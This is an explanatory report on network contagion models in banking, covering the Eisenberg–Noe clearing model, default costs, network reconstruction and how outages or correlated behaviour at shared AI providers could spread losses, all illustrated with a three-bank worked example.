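# Network contagion models and what they miss when participants change their behaviour

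## What a contagion model computes and what it holds fixed

A network contagion model calculates how trouble at one institution spreads to others. It starts from a record of who depends on whom, the loss each institution can absorb, and an initial shock, such as a fall in the value of one bank's loans. It produces a list of losses and failures. Economists developed these models mainly for banks, which lend to one another on a large scale, and work on them multiplied after the financial crisis of 2007–08 showed how little regulators knew about the debts between large financial firms. The method also suits other kinds of dependency, such as many firms' reliance on one supplier of artificial intelligence (AI).

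### Balance sheets and the debts between them

A balance sheet lists what an institution owns and what it owes. Its assets are the things of value it holds: cash, loans to households, securities, claims on other banks. Its liabilities are its debts, among them the deposits of its customers. Equity is what remains when one subtracts liabilities from assets, and it belongs to the shareholders. Caccioli (2025), in *Understanding Financial Contagion*, splits both sides according to whether the other party is inside the network, which gives the identity

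interbank assets + external assets = interbank debts + external debts + equity.

Mortgages are a typical external asset, and deposits are a typical external debt. When a bank's assets lose value, its debts stay the same, so its equity absorbs the loss. A bank with equity of 10 can lose 10 and still repay everyone. If it loses 11, it owes more than it owns and is insolvent.

The calculations in this and later sections use three invented banks, A, B and C. A has borrowed 30 from B and 10 from C, B has borrowed 30 from C, and C has borrowed 20 from A. The amounts could be in millions of any currency.

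| | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash reserves | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Other external assets | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Claim on A | – | 30 | 10 |
| Claim on B | – | – | 30 |
| Claim on C | 20 | – | – |
| **Total assets** | **100** | **100** | **110** |
| Deposits | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| Debt to A | – | – | 20 |
| Debt to B | 30 | – | – |
| Debt to C | 10 | 30 | – |
| **Total liabilities** | **90** | **90** | **100** |
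| **Equity** | **10** | **10** | **10** |

Every interbank loan appears in the table twice, as an asset of the lender and as a liability of the borrower, which connects the balance sheets in a network. Each bank is a node, and each debt is a link from the borrower to the lender, the direction in which payment is due. The pattern of links is the topology. Here it contains a loop (A owes B, B owes C, C owes A), so a shortfall that begins at one bank can come back to it.

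A bank can also be unable to pay its debts while its equity is intact. Only 20 of A's external assets is cash; the other 60 might be mortgages with decades to run. Suppose A's debts to B and C, 40 in all, fall due in the morning, but C's repayment of 20 doesn't arrive until the evening. A is solvent but cannot pay on time, which economists call illiquidity. Illiquidity can lead to insolvency, because a bank that sells long-term assets in a hurry may have to accept a price that wipes out its equity. Many contagion models don't distinguish between the two and count a bank as failed once its losses exceed its equity. Strictly, a default occurs when a debtor misses a payment, and Caccioli describes insolvency as a common stand-in for it.

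### Three channels

The literature usually separates three ways distress spreads. *Models of Financial Stability and Their Application in Stress Tests* (Aymanns, Farmer and colleagues, 2018) calls them counterparty loss, overlapping portfolios and funding liquidity.

Counterparty loss begins when a debtor cannot pay in full. If A failed and repaid half of what it owed, B would lose 15, more than its equity of 10, and fail too. C, which lent to both, would take a loss from each. The closest event to this in 2008 was the near-collapse of the American insurer AIG, which had sold several large banks guarantees against losses on pools of assets, including risky mortgages. Glasserman and Young (2016), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, point out that in many cases the pools never lost enough for the guarantees to pay out. But as the pools deteriorated, the guarantees became more valuable, and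 the banks demanded matching collateral, which nearly brought AIG down. The government then provided the money to pay the banks. A loss can therefore spread along a link before anyone has defaulted in the narrow sense.

Falling prices carry losses between institutions that have no contract with each other. If A and B own the same bond and A sells a large amount of it, the price drops and B has to value its holding at the new price. B may then sell some of everything it owns, including a security that it shares with C but not with A. Something similar happened in the first week of August 2007 to hedge funds that traded by quantitative rules. A few of them, probably after losses on mortgage securities, raised cash by selling American shares, which were the easiest things they had to sell. Algorithms at other funds joined the selling, and the funds' similar strategies were enough to spread the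 losses. The episode lasted days and closed some of the funds, although the shares were highly liquid throughout.

When funding is withdrawn, trouble spreads from lender to borrower. If depositors take their money out of C, C may decline to renew its loan of 30 to B. B has only 20 in cash, so it has to raise the other 10 by calling in part of its loan to A. Glasserman and Young use a network of four banks to show how closely this resembles a chain of defaults. One bank has claims of 260 and debts of 250. Households that owe it 160 repay only 40, which leaves it 140 to divide among its creditors in proportion to what it owes them. Two other banks default as a result, and their defaults cause the fourth to default too. Because the fourth owes money to the first, the first has at most 131.5 to pay out, not 140, and the payments have to be recalculated. With every link reversed, the same numbers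 describe a run in which households withdraw 120 of their deposits, the bank cuts its lending, and the cuts spread through the other banks back to it.

The bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers in September 2008 looked more like a run than a chain of defaults. Its most important direct effect was the failure of one money-market fund that held Lehman debt. Investors then pulled out of other money-market funds, including some that held no Lehman debt, and lenders across the system hoarded cash.

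### Cascades and correlated failures

In a cascade, an earlier loss or failure causes each later one through a link. In a correlated failure, many institutions fail together because they share a cause. This is usually a common exposure, meaning something they all hold or depend on, so one shock reaches all of them without passing between them. If A, B and C each held the same government's bonds and each lost 12 on them, all three would be insolvent at once, even though none had missed a payment to another. To distinguish the two cases, we can ask whether a bank would still have failed if every other bank had repaid it in full.

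The American savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s is an almost perfect example of correlated failure. These small mortgage lenders earned fixed rates on old loans while the rates they paid depositors climbed, and many moved into risky commercial property in the same region, the Southwest. Hundreds failed, at an estimated cost of $160 billion. They had lent each other almost nothing, so a map of the debts between them would have shown very few links.

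Correlated failure also seems to be more common than cascades. Upper (2011), in *Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets*, concluded that the vast majority of banking crises followed shocks that hit several banks at once. He knew of no bank that had failed through losses on loans to other banks, though the German bank Herstatt arguably came close in 1974. But governments tend to step in before losses can spread, which weakens this as evidence against cascades. In an older study of 104 bank failures that Upper cites, almost three quarters involved a bailout.

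Shared losses and cascades also reinforce each other. A shared loss of 6 would leave each of the three banks with equity of 4. B would then fail even if A repaid 85 per cent of its debt to B, because B would lose 4.5. The distinction matters for policy because a cap on how much one bank may lend to another limits cascades but does little about a cause that all the banks share.

### What stays fixed, and why

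A contagion model holds behaviour fixed when the modeller decides, before the shock arrives, which links exist, how large they are, and the response rule each participant follows as its situation worsens. In the simplest models, participants pay in full if they can and otherwise share out what they have. In Upper's description, banks in such models "sit tight" as problems mount at the firms they have lent to. A fixed rule can also be active. For example, a model may have every bank sell assets whenever its leverage, the ratio of assets to equity, passes some limit. Behaviour is still fixed because no bank ever switches to another rule. Such a model leaves out behavioural feedback, in which participants change what they do because of the crisis and the change alters the crisis.

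The European Banking Authority (EBA), a European Union regulator, tests large banks one by one against a common bad scenario. The test makes the same assumption as the contagion models, although it is not a network model itself. Under the draft rules for the *2027 EU-wide stress test* (2026), banks project three years of results on a static balance sheet. They replace whatever matures with something similar, keep the same mix of business, and may not assume any capital measures after the end of 2026. In these projections, a bank can therefore go through three bad years without cutting its lending or raising money from shareholders.

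Modellers hold banks' behaviour fixed for practical reasons, not as a forecast. The EBA's stated purpose is to compare banks consistently, which would be hard if each bank could assume its own way of avoiding losses. Data are also limited, because supervisors can collect figures on loans but no register records what a bank would do in a panic. Caccioli adds that researchers kept to static networks partly because they needed to begin with simpler models.

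Models in which each bank's best move depends on what the others do are also hard to solve. The modeller has to find choices that are consistent with one another, and there may be several such sets. For example, depositors have reason to withdraw their money if they expect a run, but to leave it in the bank if they expect calm. Glasserman and Young describe the resulting trade-off. A well-known 2000 model by Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale derives the decisions of banks and depositors from their interests, but it covers only four banks. Later work by Prasanna Gai, Andrew Haldane and Sujit Kapadia covers large and varied networks, but its banks follow simple rules.

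How wrong the assumption is depends on how fast events unfold. Caccioli defends it for scenarios short enough to treat the network as fixed. Upper accepts it only for events that are both unforeseen and very quick, and he thinks wholly unanticipated failures are rare if they happen at all. Usually other banks have seen the trouble for some time, and they cut credit lines, let loans lapse, or move their derivatives contracts elsewhere. These steps protect them but put more pressure on the weak bank. The cost of insuring Lehman's debt against default rose for months before the bank failed, and Lehman found it increasingly hard to borrow. No major institution then failed because of what Lehman owed it, though massive government support may be part of the reason. Instead, uncertainty spread about who stood to lose, and it brought the financial system to a standstill, which no simulation at the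 time included.

A model that holds behaviour fixed can overstate or understate the risk of contagion, depending on what the participants actually do. Banks that reduce their exposures early may escape losses that the model assigns to them, in which case it overstates the risk. But Caccioli also reports a model in which banks sell assets early to bring their leverage back down. Their sales depress prices for everyone, and the system becomes less stable than when the same banks do nothing until they are insolvent.

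Adding more behavioural rules helps only up to a point. Aymanns and colleagues, who favour simulations with explicit rules of behaviour, concede that even carefully calibrated rules can fail in new situations, when participants change how they act. Upper seems about right that the static models give a rough idea of whether contagion is a danger and which banks matter most, but are a poor guide to what a policy would achieve in the middle of a crisis.

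### From clearing models to AI agents

The modern line of work begins with *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (Eisenberg and Noe, 2001), which showed how to compute what every firm in a network pays when each one's ability to pay depends on the others. In 2012 Stefano Battiston and colleagues introduced DebtRank, which passes losses on to lenders as soon as a borrower weakens. Models were slower to include behaviour. Gai, Haldane and Kapadia modelled cash hoarding in 2011, but Hüser's 2015 survey, *Too Interconnected to Fail*, still found that most interbank models treated the network as static and set from outside the model, and called for models of how banks react to shocks. Simulations with more active participants have followed, and the most recent experiments use AI agents as the participants. These agents are programs that use an AI model to decide and act for their owner.

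Older contagion models can handle part of the problem well for a sector that relies on AI. If several banks buy the same fraud-detection model from one supplier, an analyst can record that dependency in advance and work out what happens if the supplier fails. Agents that manage cash or trade are a harder case. If many of them ran on the same model and all decided, an hour into a crisis, to stop paying or start selling, the cause would be their similarity, which no record of debts shows, much as with the hedge funds of August 2007. Financial authorities have begun to warn about this possibility. We therefore need to find out what a map of links can show about how an AI failure spreads, and how much it misses when the agents change strategy during the crisis.

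## Drawing the network of a sector that depends on AI

In a network of debts between banks, the nodes are easy to choose because each bank is a legal entity with its own balance sheet. Choosing nodes is harder in a network of AI suppliers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a supply chain that starts with the developer who trains a model. One or more deployers then adapt the model to a particular purpose, typically on a cloud company's computers, and a firm such as a bank uses the result. The bank may know only the company that supplies it directly. An analyst has to follow the chain far enough to reach the failure under study. For example, a map that stops at the vendors of fraud-detection tools cannot show that two rival vendors rent from the same cloud company.

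We can add one AI provider, P, to the three-bank example. A and B buy from P, and C does the same work with its own staff. The map gains two links, from P to A and from P to B, which point in the direction a failure would travel. The obvious weight for a debt link is the amount owed, but a dependency link needs another measure, which depends on what happens when the provider fails.

### Three kinds of AI failure

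In an outage, the provider stops and its users lose the service. Say that A and B use P to screen payments and loan applications, and that each day without it costs either bank 2 in lost business and overtime. A kept its old screening team and can go back to manual work after one day. B let its team go and needs six days to hire people or connect another supplier. If *c* is the daily cost, *T* the length of the outage in days, and *s* the number of days a user needs to switch supplier or fall back on staff, then

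loss = *c* × min(*T*, *s*).

A four-day outage costs A 2 and B 8. Both survive, but B has only 2 of equity left. If the outage lasts eight days, A still loses only 2, but B loses 12 and is insolvent. B's assets are then worth 88 against debts of 90, so C, which lent B 30, could lose up to 2. The formula is crude, because manual work also costs more than P did and some customers may never come back. But A and B buy the same service and lose the same amount per day, and only B is in danger, because it takes longer to replace the provider. The weight should therefore include the time a user needs to do so.

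With a shared wrong output, the provider keeps running but several users act on the same mistake. For example, P's model might value loans for A and B, and a faulty update might make it overstate their value. When the error is discovered, both banks write down their long-term assets by 20 per cent. A loses 12 of its 60 and is insolvent. B loses 10 of its 50, which leaves it with no equity but just able to pay everyone. So far the losses come from a common exposure. A cascade can follow, because A cannot repay all its debts and any loss on B's loan of 30 to A would make B insolvent too. C could then lose money even though it never bought anything from P, because it has lent the two banks 40 between them.

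In a correlated strategy change, AI agents that run on the same or similar models all switch to the same new behaviour at once. Suppose banks A and C both let agents manage their cash, and C's agent comes from another vendor but uses a model much like P's. When bad news arrives, both agents hold back payments. P is running normally, and each agent's decision may be sensible for its own bank, so there is no outage or error to fix. No debt or supply contract connects the two decisions.

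Reed and colleagues treat this risk separately from dependence on a few providers. They point out that agents trained on overlapping data may converge on similar strategies without collaborating. A shared provider is therefore only a clue to whether agents will act alike, because agents from different providers may also do so, and agents from the same provider may act differently if their owners give them different instructions. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, lists the features of AI agents that could matter for the whole market: how varied the models and data are, how directly a decision leads to a trade or payment, how much authority the agents have, how visible they are to supervisors, and how concentrated the infrastructure is. A map of links records only the last of these well. To include a correlated strategy change, the modeller has to alter the response rules of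 several participants at once.

### Provider as node or as common shock

For outages and wrong outputs, the analyst can leave P off the map and enter the losses directly on the users' balance sheets. These losses are 2 for A and 12 for B after the eight-day outage, or 12 for A and 10 for B after the valuation error. This treats the problem at P as a common shock to its users. As long as problems spread only from P to its users, the result is the same as with P on the map, and the method needs less data. It also suits wrong outputs better than removing P from the network, because P keeps running during a valuation error and the damage depends on what each bank did with the valuation.

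The provider needs its own node when problems can spread in ways that a common shock of fixed size leaves out. P may rent its computers from a company that also serves C, and an outage there would then hit all three banks. If A and B both turn to the same rival supplier, it may lack the capacity to serve them, and *s* rises for both. P also loses fees if A and B fail, and may then have to cut back its service to other customers.

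Debts, payments and technology can share one network or form separate layers with the same banks in each. Separate layers work better for outages. Suppose all the debts among the three banks fall due today, and A and B cannot send payments while P is down. The debt layer shows no loss, because every bank is solvent and A and B will pay once the service returns. In the payment layer, C receives none of the 40 due to it, uses its entire cash reserve of 20 to pay A, and ends the day with no cash for withdrawals. A single layer would tend to hide this shortage, and it would also mix amounts owed with costs per day, which can't be added together. But each layer needs its own data. For the valuation error, which works through equity, the debt layer and a common shock are enough.

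### What data exist on suppliers

A fairly detailed map exists for technology suppliers in general. *Cyber Vulnerabilities at Large US Financial Institutions and Their Third-Party Service Providers* (Chang, Dice and colleagues, 2025), published by the Federal Reserve, covers the 100 largest American banks and the 100 largest nonbank financial firms. It uses data from CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk, to identify about 200 providers whose failure could cause large losses at many firms at once. Five services were each linked to at least 95 of the banks and 95 of the nonbanks: Microsoft Exchange Online, Amazon Web Services (AWS), DigiCert, Cloudflare and Microsoft Azure. The providers also looked more vulnerable than their customers. About 55 per cent of them combined weak security with high exposure to attack, compared with 27 per cent of the banks and 42 per cent of the nonbanks.

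Chang and colleagues then simulated 24 disasters, up to 50,000 times each. Destructive malware at a cloud provider affected as many as 90 of the banks. In the worst one in a thousand runs, the banks together lost $43.5 billion or more, compared with about $3.5 billion for a year of routine incidents. The median loss from the cloud scenario was only $0.2 billion. Business interruption caused most of the damage in most of the worst scenarios, which again makes *s* important. The simulations in effect calculate only the common shock. They leave out the spread of losses from one financial firm to another, which a contagion model would add.

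The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British financial firms behave, regularly survey firms about AI. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the latest results, from 196 firms. Outside suppliers provided 39 per cent of the AI systems that firms reported and 53 per cent of those that firms classed as highly material, up from 33 and 35 per cent in 2024. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79 per cent of the reported relationships. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that in the earlier survey the top three had 73 per cent of cloud relationships, 44 per cent for models and 33 per cent for data. Different firms answered each time, so the rise from 73 to 79 per cent may not mean much. The gap between cloud and models in 2024 is large enough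 to matter, and it suggests that the worst bottleneck was in the computers that run the models.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 76 per cent of the financial firms surveyed used models from OpenAI, 57 per cent from Google and 35 per cent from Anthropic. These shares add up to well over 100 per cent, so many firms use more than one developer. Such a firm might have a backup ready, or it might use each developer's models for a different task and have no backup for any of them.

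None of these figures gives the switching time, *s*. The analyst has to get it from the firms, preferably from drills in which they turn the service off and time the recovery. Asking firms for an estimate may not be enough, because many don't know their outside systems well. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news account of the British survey published by 凤凰网, reports that only 24 per cent of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81 per cent relied mainly on the supplier's assurances.

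The daily cost *c* depends on how much work firms hand to AI. Of the 105 firms that completed the full British survey, 80 per cent had deployed AI agents, but only 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9 per cent expected to use agents within the next year for tasks like executing trades or initiating payments. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) also found little evidence that firms used advanced AI for core decisions such as lending or trading. For now, outages and wrong outputs are probably the more pressing risks for most firms. This could change quickly. By November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) was warning that advances in AI, including more sophisticated agents, were deepening connections across the financial system through common technologies and providers.

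### Estimating the missing links

Maps of debts have gaps as well, because loans between banks are confidential. An analyst often knows only each bank's total lending to and borrowing from the others. *Reconstruction methods for networks* (Squartini, Caldarelli and colleagues, 2018) reviews methods for estimating individual links from such partial information.

The classic method is maximum entropy, which assumes as little as possible beyond what the analyst knows. In its simplest form, it finds the debts that match the known totals and maximise −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each debt's share of all interbank lending. This makes the debts as even as the totals allow. In the three-bank example, A owes 40 in total, B owes 30 and C owes 20, while A is owed 20, B 30 and C 40. The method gives the following estimates.

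| Debt | Actual | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A owes B | 30 | 18.4 |
| A owes C | 10 | 21.6 |
| B owes A | 0 | 11.6 |
| B owes C | 30 | 18.4 |
| C owes A | 20 | 8.4 |
| C owes B | 0 | 11.6 |

If A repays 60 per cent of its interbank debts, B actually loses 12 and fails. On the estimated map, B loses 7.4, C loses 8.6, and both survive. Maximum entropy misses B's failure because it breaks up a large loan. If A repays only 40 per cent, B and C both fail at once on the estimated map, with losses of 11.1 and 12.9. In reality, A's default would directly bring down only B, and whether C failed would depend on how much B could still pay. Because maximum entropy links every bank to every other, we should expect it to understate contagion after moderate losses and sometimes overstate it after severe ones.

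Sparse methods do the opposite and use the fewest links that fit the totals. Here they happen to recover the actual network exactly, because no other network that fits has as few as four links. But in a network of hundreds of banks, many sparse patterns fit, and the one chosen may give a bank the wrong partners. Sparse maps also concentrate lending in a few large loans, which tends to exaggerate the damage one default does to a lender and can miss other banks that the losses would actually reach.

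With sampling, the analyst generates many networks that fit the totals, runs the contagion model on each, and reports the range of results instead of relying on a single network. In the three-bank example, the possible networks differ only in how much C owes B, which can be anything from 0 to 20. If A defaults and repays 60 per cent of its debts, B fails when C owes it less than 5, C fails when it owes B more than 15, and both survive when the amount is in between. If every value is equally likely, B and C each have a 25 per cent chance of failing and there is a 50 per cent chance that both survive, so we can't tell from the totals alone which bank is more at risk.

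These probabilities depend on how the sampling weights the possible networks. Squartini and colleagues note that reconstruction usually assumes the known part of a network is representative of the rest, and that this assumption makes reconstruction less accurate for very uneven networks. Supplier networks are very uneven because a handful of companies serve almost everyone.

Supplier links are also harder to estimate than debts because no balance sheet reports a bank's total dependence on AI. If we knew only that P had two customers among the three banks, there would be three possible maps. In the two maps where A is a customer, the valuation error makes A insolvent. In the third, the customers are B and C, each loses exactly its equity of 10, and all three banks can still pay their debts.

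### Reading the map and checking it

The map is useful to an analyst even before any simulation. A provider's reach is how much of the sector depends on it, directly or through others. P directly serves A and B, which hold 200 of the three banks' 310 in total assets. It also reaches C indirectly, since C's loans to A and B are four times C's equity. Concentration is the share of all dependency links that belong to the largest providers, which was 79 per cent in the British survey. A single point of failure is a provider that many firms rely on and cannot replace in time, so to find one an analyst needs to know how long customers would take to switch as well as how many there are.

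Regulators already act on this sort of information. Britain has designated AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*. Three regulators will jointly oversee the four providers, because the providers' failure could threaten the country's financial stability.

The number of banks an incident affects is a poor guide to the size of the losses. In the simulations by Chang and colleagues, the costliest scenario for the banks was a data theft from a large e-commerce platform. The theft affected at most four banks, but its extreme loss was $83.9 billion, almost twice that of the cloud malware that hit up to 90.

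Some errors in a map can be found by checking the map itself. In a map of loans between banks, borrower and lender should report the same amount for each loan, and each bank's links should add up to the totals on its balance sheet. Supplier maps have no such totals, but gaps can still reveal errors. In the data that Chang and colleagues used, only 93 of the 100 banks have a recorded provider of operating systems, programming languages and similar software. No large bank can operate without these, so the other seven banks' links are either missing or lead to companies outside the 200. Chang and colleagues also warn of false links, because CyberCube matches company names across databases and sometimes attaches a provider to the wrong firm.

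Past outages are a stronger check on the map. If a bank lost service when a provider went down but the map shows no link between them, a link is missing, perhaps one that runs through another supplier. If a bank with a recorded link carried on as usual, either the link is false or its weight is too high because the bank had a fallback. The faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024 is a good test case because it disrupted many institutions at once.

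## Computing who pays whom after a default: the Eisenberg–Noe model

After a default, a bank may pay less than it owes, and how much it pays depends on what its own debtors pay. The debts among the three banks form a loop, so an analyst can't calculate A's payment first and then move on to the others. Eisenberg and Noe showed how to calculate all the payments at once, giving a list called the clearing vector. According to *Clearing Sections of Lattice Liability Networks* (Ghrist, Gould and colleagues, 2025), central banks around the world have since built models of this family into their stress tests.

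### Three rules and one equation

The model applies three rules that resemble bankruptcy law. Under limited liability, a bank never pays out more than it has, because its shareholders don't have to add money. Debt has priority over equity, so shareholders keep nothing until the bank has paid its creditors in full. If the bank can't pay everyone in full, it pays pro rata, which means that every creditor receives the same fraction of its claim.

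Taken together, the rules make each bank pay either everything it owes or everything it has, whichever is smaller. In symbols,

p = min(p̄, e + Πᵀp).

- p is the clearing vector, with one payment for each bank. It is the unknown, and it appears on both sides because one bank's payment is another's income.
- p̄ lists each bank's total debts, including deposits: 90 for A, 90 for B and 100 for C.
- e lists each bank's external assets: 80, 70 and 70 before any shock.
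- Π is a table of shares. Its entry πᵢⱼ is the fraction of bank i's debts that it owes to bank j. A owes 30 of its 90 to B, so that entry is 1/3.
- ᵀ flips the table so that it runs from creditor to debtor. Πᵀp is then the amount each bank receives from the others.

For a single bank i, the equation says that pᵢ = min(p̄ᵢ, eᵢ + Σⱼ πⱼᵢ pⱼ). Applied to the example, it gives three lines:

A pays min(90, 80 + C's payment ÷ 5)
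B pays min(90, 70 + A's payment ÷ 3)
C pays min(100, 70 + A's payment ÷ 9 + B's payment ÷ 3)

Each bank owes more than half of its debt to depositors, who are not banks. In *Sensitivity of the Eisenberg-Noe clearing vector to individual interbank liabilities*, Feinstein, Pang and colleagues (2017) describe the usual solution of adding one outside node for the rest of the economy. Here, that node receives what the banks pay their depositors and owes the banks nothing.

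### Why a solution exists, and when there is only one

The calculation starts by assuming that every bank pays in full, then uses the equation to check what each could afford. Some payments may fall. Putting the lower payments back into the equation may reduce payments further but can't raise any, because a bank that receives less never pays more. Since payments also can't fall below zero, repeating this step makes them converge to a clearing vector. This is the greatest clearing vector, meaning that no bank pays more in any other solution.

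The example has only one clearing vector. If there were two, each bank's payment could differ between them by no more than its receipts did. But if A's payment differed by 9, only 4 of that would reach other banks, because the other 5 goes to depositors. Banks would receive only a third of any difference in B's payment and a fifth of any difference in C's. Added up across the three banks, the differences in receipts would therefore be smaller than the differences in payments, which is impossible if no bank's payment can differ by more than its receipts.

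The solution is not unique when money can circulate among banks without any leaving. If two banks owe each other 1 and have no other assets or creditors, both can pay any equal amount from 0 to 1, since each pays with what it receives from the other. Eisenberg and Noe exclude such cases by requiring the network to be regular. A network is regular if, for every bank, the group made up of that bank, its creditors, their creditors and so on has some external assets. A network in which every bank has external assets is always regular.

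### The fictitious default algorithm

Repeating the equation can take many passes to settle. Eisenberg and Noe's fictitious default algorithm gets to the same answer faster:

1. Assume that every bank pays in full.
2. Work out what each bank would then have. Any bank that still can't cover its debts must be in default, since no other assumption would give it more money.
3. Let the defaulting banks pay everything they have and the rest pay in full. If defaulting banks owe each other money, this means solving a few simultaneous linear equations.
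4. Check the remaining banks against the new payments. If another one now falls short, add it to the defaults and go back to step 3. Otherwise stop.

A bank never leaves the list of defaults, so with *n* banks, at most *n* rounds can add a new default, as Feinstein and Sojmark (2019) note in *A Dynamic Default Contagion Model*. The rounds distinguish the initial defaults from those that follow, because only the banks that default in the first round would have failed even if everyone had repaid them in full. The rounds don't represent days or hours.

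### The three banks after a faulty credit model

Suppose A relied on an AI model to judge its borrowers, and the model missed many bad risks. The bad loans cost A 28, which leaves it with external assets of 52. B and C lose nothing directly.

If everyone else pays in full, A has 72 (52 plus 20 from C) and owes 90. It defaults and pays 80 per cent of each claim. B receives 24 instead of 30, C receives 8 instead of 10, and depositors receive 40 instead of 50. B now has 94 and owes 90, while C has 108 and owes 100. Both can pay in full, so the algorithm stops with A as the only failure.

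| Who bears the loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| A's shareholders | 10 |
| A's depositors | 10 |
| B's shareholders | 6 |
| C's shareholders | 2 |
| **Total** | **28** |

The total equals the original loss, as it would for a shock of any size. Every payment that one party fails to make is a payment that another fails to receive, so the shortfalls between banks cancel out, and clearing distributes the loss without adding to it. If total losses in a contagion model exceed the shock, some other mechanism must be adding the excess.

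The pro rata rule affects the results more than it may seem to. If the law puts depositors first, A pays its depositors 50 and has 22 left for debts of 40 to the other banks. B then loses 13.5 and fails, and C loses 8 and survives. The total loss is still 28, but shareholders bear all of it and two banks fail instead of one. An analyst therefore needs to know how creditors rank before using the simple version of the model.

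Errors in the debt data also affect the model's results. When Feinstein and colleagues varied the debts in a data set of European banks, the same banks tended to default, but the amounts paid could change considerably. The three-bank example shows the same pattern. With the maximum-entropy estimate of the debts, A is still the only bank to default, but its default costs B 3.7 and C 4.3 instead of the true 6 and 2.

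### When failure itself destroys value

A failed bank usually pays out less than its assets were worth the day before. Lawyers take fees, assets sold quickly fetch low prices, and creditors have to wait. Rogers and Veraart (2013), in *Failure and Rescue in an Interbank Network*, added these default costs to the model. Banks that can pay in full still do, but a bank that can't pays out only a fraction of what it has. The fraction can differ between external assets and claims on banks, but the example uses 75 per cent for both.

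The algorithm now takes four rounds.

| Round | Banks in default | A pays (of 90) | B pays (of 90) | C pays (of 100) | Next to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 90 | 90 | 100 | A, which has 72 |
| 2 | A | 54 | 90 | 100 | B, which has 88 |
| 3 | A, B | 54 | 66 | 100 | C, which has 98 |
| 4 | A, B, C | 49.9 | 65.0 | 72.9 | – |

In the last round each payment depends on the others, so we solve three equations together. For example, A pays 75 per cent of 52 plus a fifth of C's payment. The banks pay about 55, 72 and 73 per cent of what they owe. Shareholders lose all 30 of their equity and depositors lose about 61. A loss of 28 on bad loans has grown to about 91, because the three failures destroyed another 63 of value.

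The outcome depends heavily on the recovery rate. B can absorb a loss of 10, so it survives if A repays at least two thirds of its debt, which requires A to recover more than about 83 per cent of its assets. Between roughly 80 and 83 per cent, A and B fail and C survives. Below roughly 80 per cent, all three fail. An analyst is unlikely to know the recovery rate this precisely in advance, so a single figure for the number of failures would be misleading here. Feinstein and Sojmark point out that the cascade model Prasanna Gai and Sujit Kapadia published in 2010 in effect assumes that creditors of a failed bank recover nothing.

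Default costs also give other banks a reason to rescue a failing bank, an incentive Rogers and Veraart studied. A is 18 short. If B and C each contribute 9, A pays everyone, and B and C keep equity of 1 each. If they let A fail, they lose everything. Without default costs, they would lose only 8 between them when A fails, so spending 18 on a rescue would make no sense. The clearing equation doesn't include rescues, so an analyst has to check for them separately.

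Default costs also make the calculation harder. Without them, one can find the clearing vector by maximising total payments, subject to no bank paying more than it owes or has. This is a linear programme, which computers can solve quickly even for large networks. Ararat and Meimanjanov (2021), in *Computation of systemic risk measures*, show that default costs require an extra yes-or-no variable for each bank, because a bank's payment drops suddenly when it fails. As a result, when regulators work out how much extra capital would make the system safe, they may find that two ways of spreading it across the banks are both safe enough but a compromise halfway between them is not.

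### More than one possible outcome

With default costs, the same balance sheets can have several clearing vectors, even when every bank has plenty of external assets. Suppose a failed bank recovers only half of its assets, and consider the three banks before any shock, when none of their loans has gone bad. In one solution, everyone pays in full. In another, all three default and pay about 49, 47 and 45 per cent of their debts. These defaults sustain one another. C pays so little that A has only 89 against debts of 90, so A defaults and loses half of its assets. B then can't pay in full because of its losses on A, and C can't because of its losses on A and B.

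Researchers nearly always report the greatest clearing vector. Feinstein and Sojmark justify this by noting that it gives every bank the most equity of any solution, so all banks would prefer it. It also leaves the least debt unpaid, and an analyst arrives at it by starting from full payment and letting banks fail only when they must.

The argument is sound if someone, such as a central bank, can get everyone to settle on the best outcome. It is less convincing in a panic, when each bank may expect the others to default. The greatest vector is the most favourable result that the balance sheets permit. In this example, an analyst can find the bad solution by starting from payments of zero and raising them as far as possible. The difference between the two solutions shows how much the outcome depends on confidence.

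### How likely contagion through debts is

The analysis so far takes the shock as given. Young and Glasserman (2014), in *How likely is contagion in financial networks?*, asked how likely it is that one bank's losses bring down others through debts alone. They bound this probability using each bank's size, leverage, and financial connectivity, which is the share of its debts owed to other financial institutions.

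The logic starts from the fact that clearing only shares out losses. Suppose a shock hits bank i and nobody else. Its own equity, wᵢ, absorbs the first part. Of what remains, only a fraction βᵢ, the bank's connectivity, can reach other banks. To bring down a particular group of banks, that fraction has to wipe out their combined equity. The shock must therefore be at least

wᵢ + (1/βᵢ) × (combined equity of the group).

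A owes 40 of its 90 to banks, so its connectivity is 4/9. A would have to lose at least 10 + 10 × 9/4 = 32.5 to bring down B, so a loss of 28 could not do so under any pattern of debts. The true threshold is 40, because A owes part of its interbank debt to C. The bound of 32.5 is looser than a full calculation, but it requires only balance sheets, so it is useful when nobody knows who has lent to whom.

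A low probability means little without something to compare it with. *How likely is contagion in financial networks?* calls contagion weak if it is no more likely than independent shocks that hit all the same banks directly. Assume that every bank faces the same odds of losing any given percentage of its external assets, and that a bank which has already lost some amount is no more likely to lose a further amount than it was at the start. For contagion from bank i to a single bank j, the condition for weakness then reduces to

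eⱼ ≥ βᵢ × eᵢ.

Contagion from one bank to another is weak if the second bank's external assets are at least as large as the first bank's external assets multiplied by the first bank's connectivity. B's external assets are 70 and the threshold is about 36, so contagion from A to B is weak, meaning that separate losses are more likely to ruin both banks than A's failure is to cause B's. The condition fails when a large bank with many debts to other banks threatens a much smaller one. Young and Glasserman likewise find the strongest spillovers where banks differ in size and the first one is highly leveraged and well connected.

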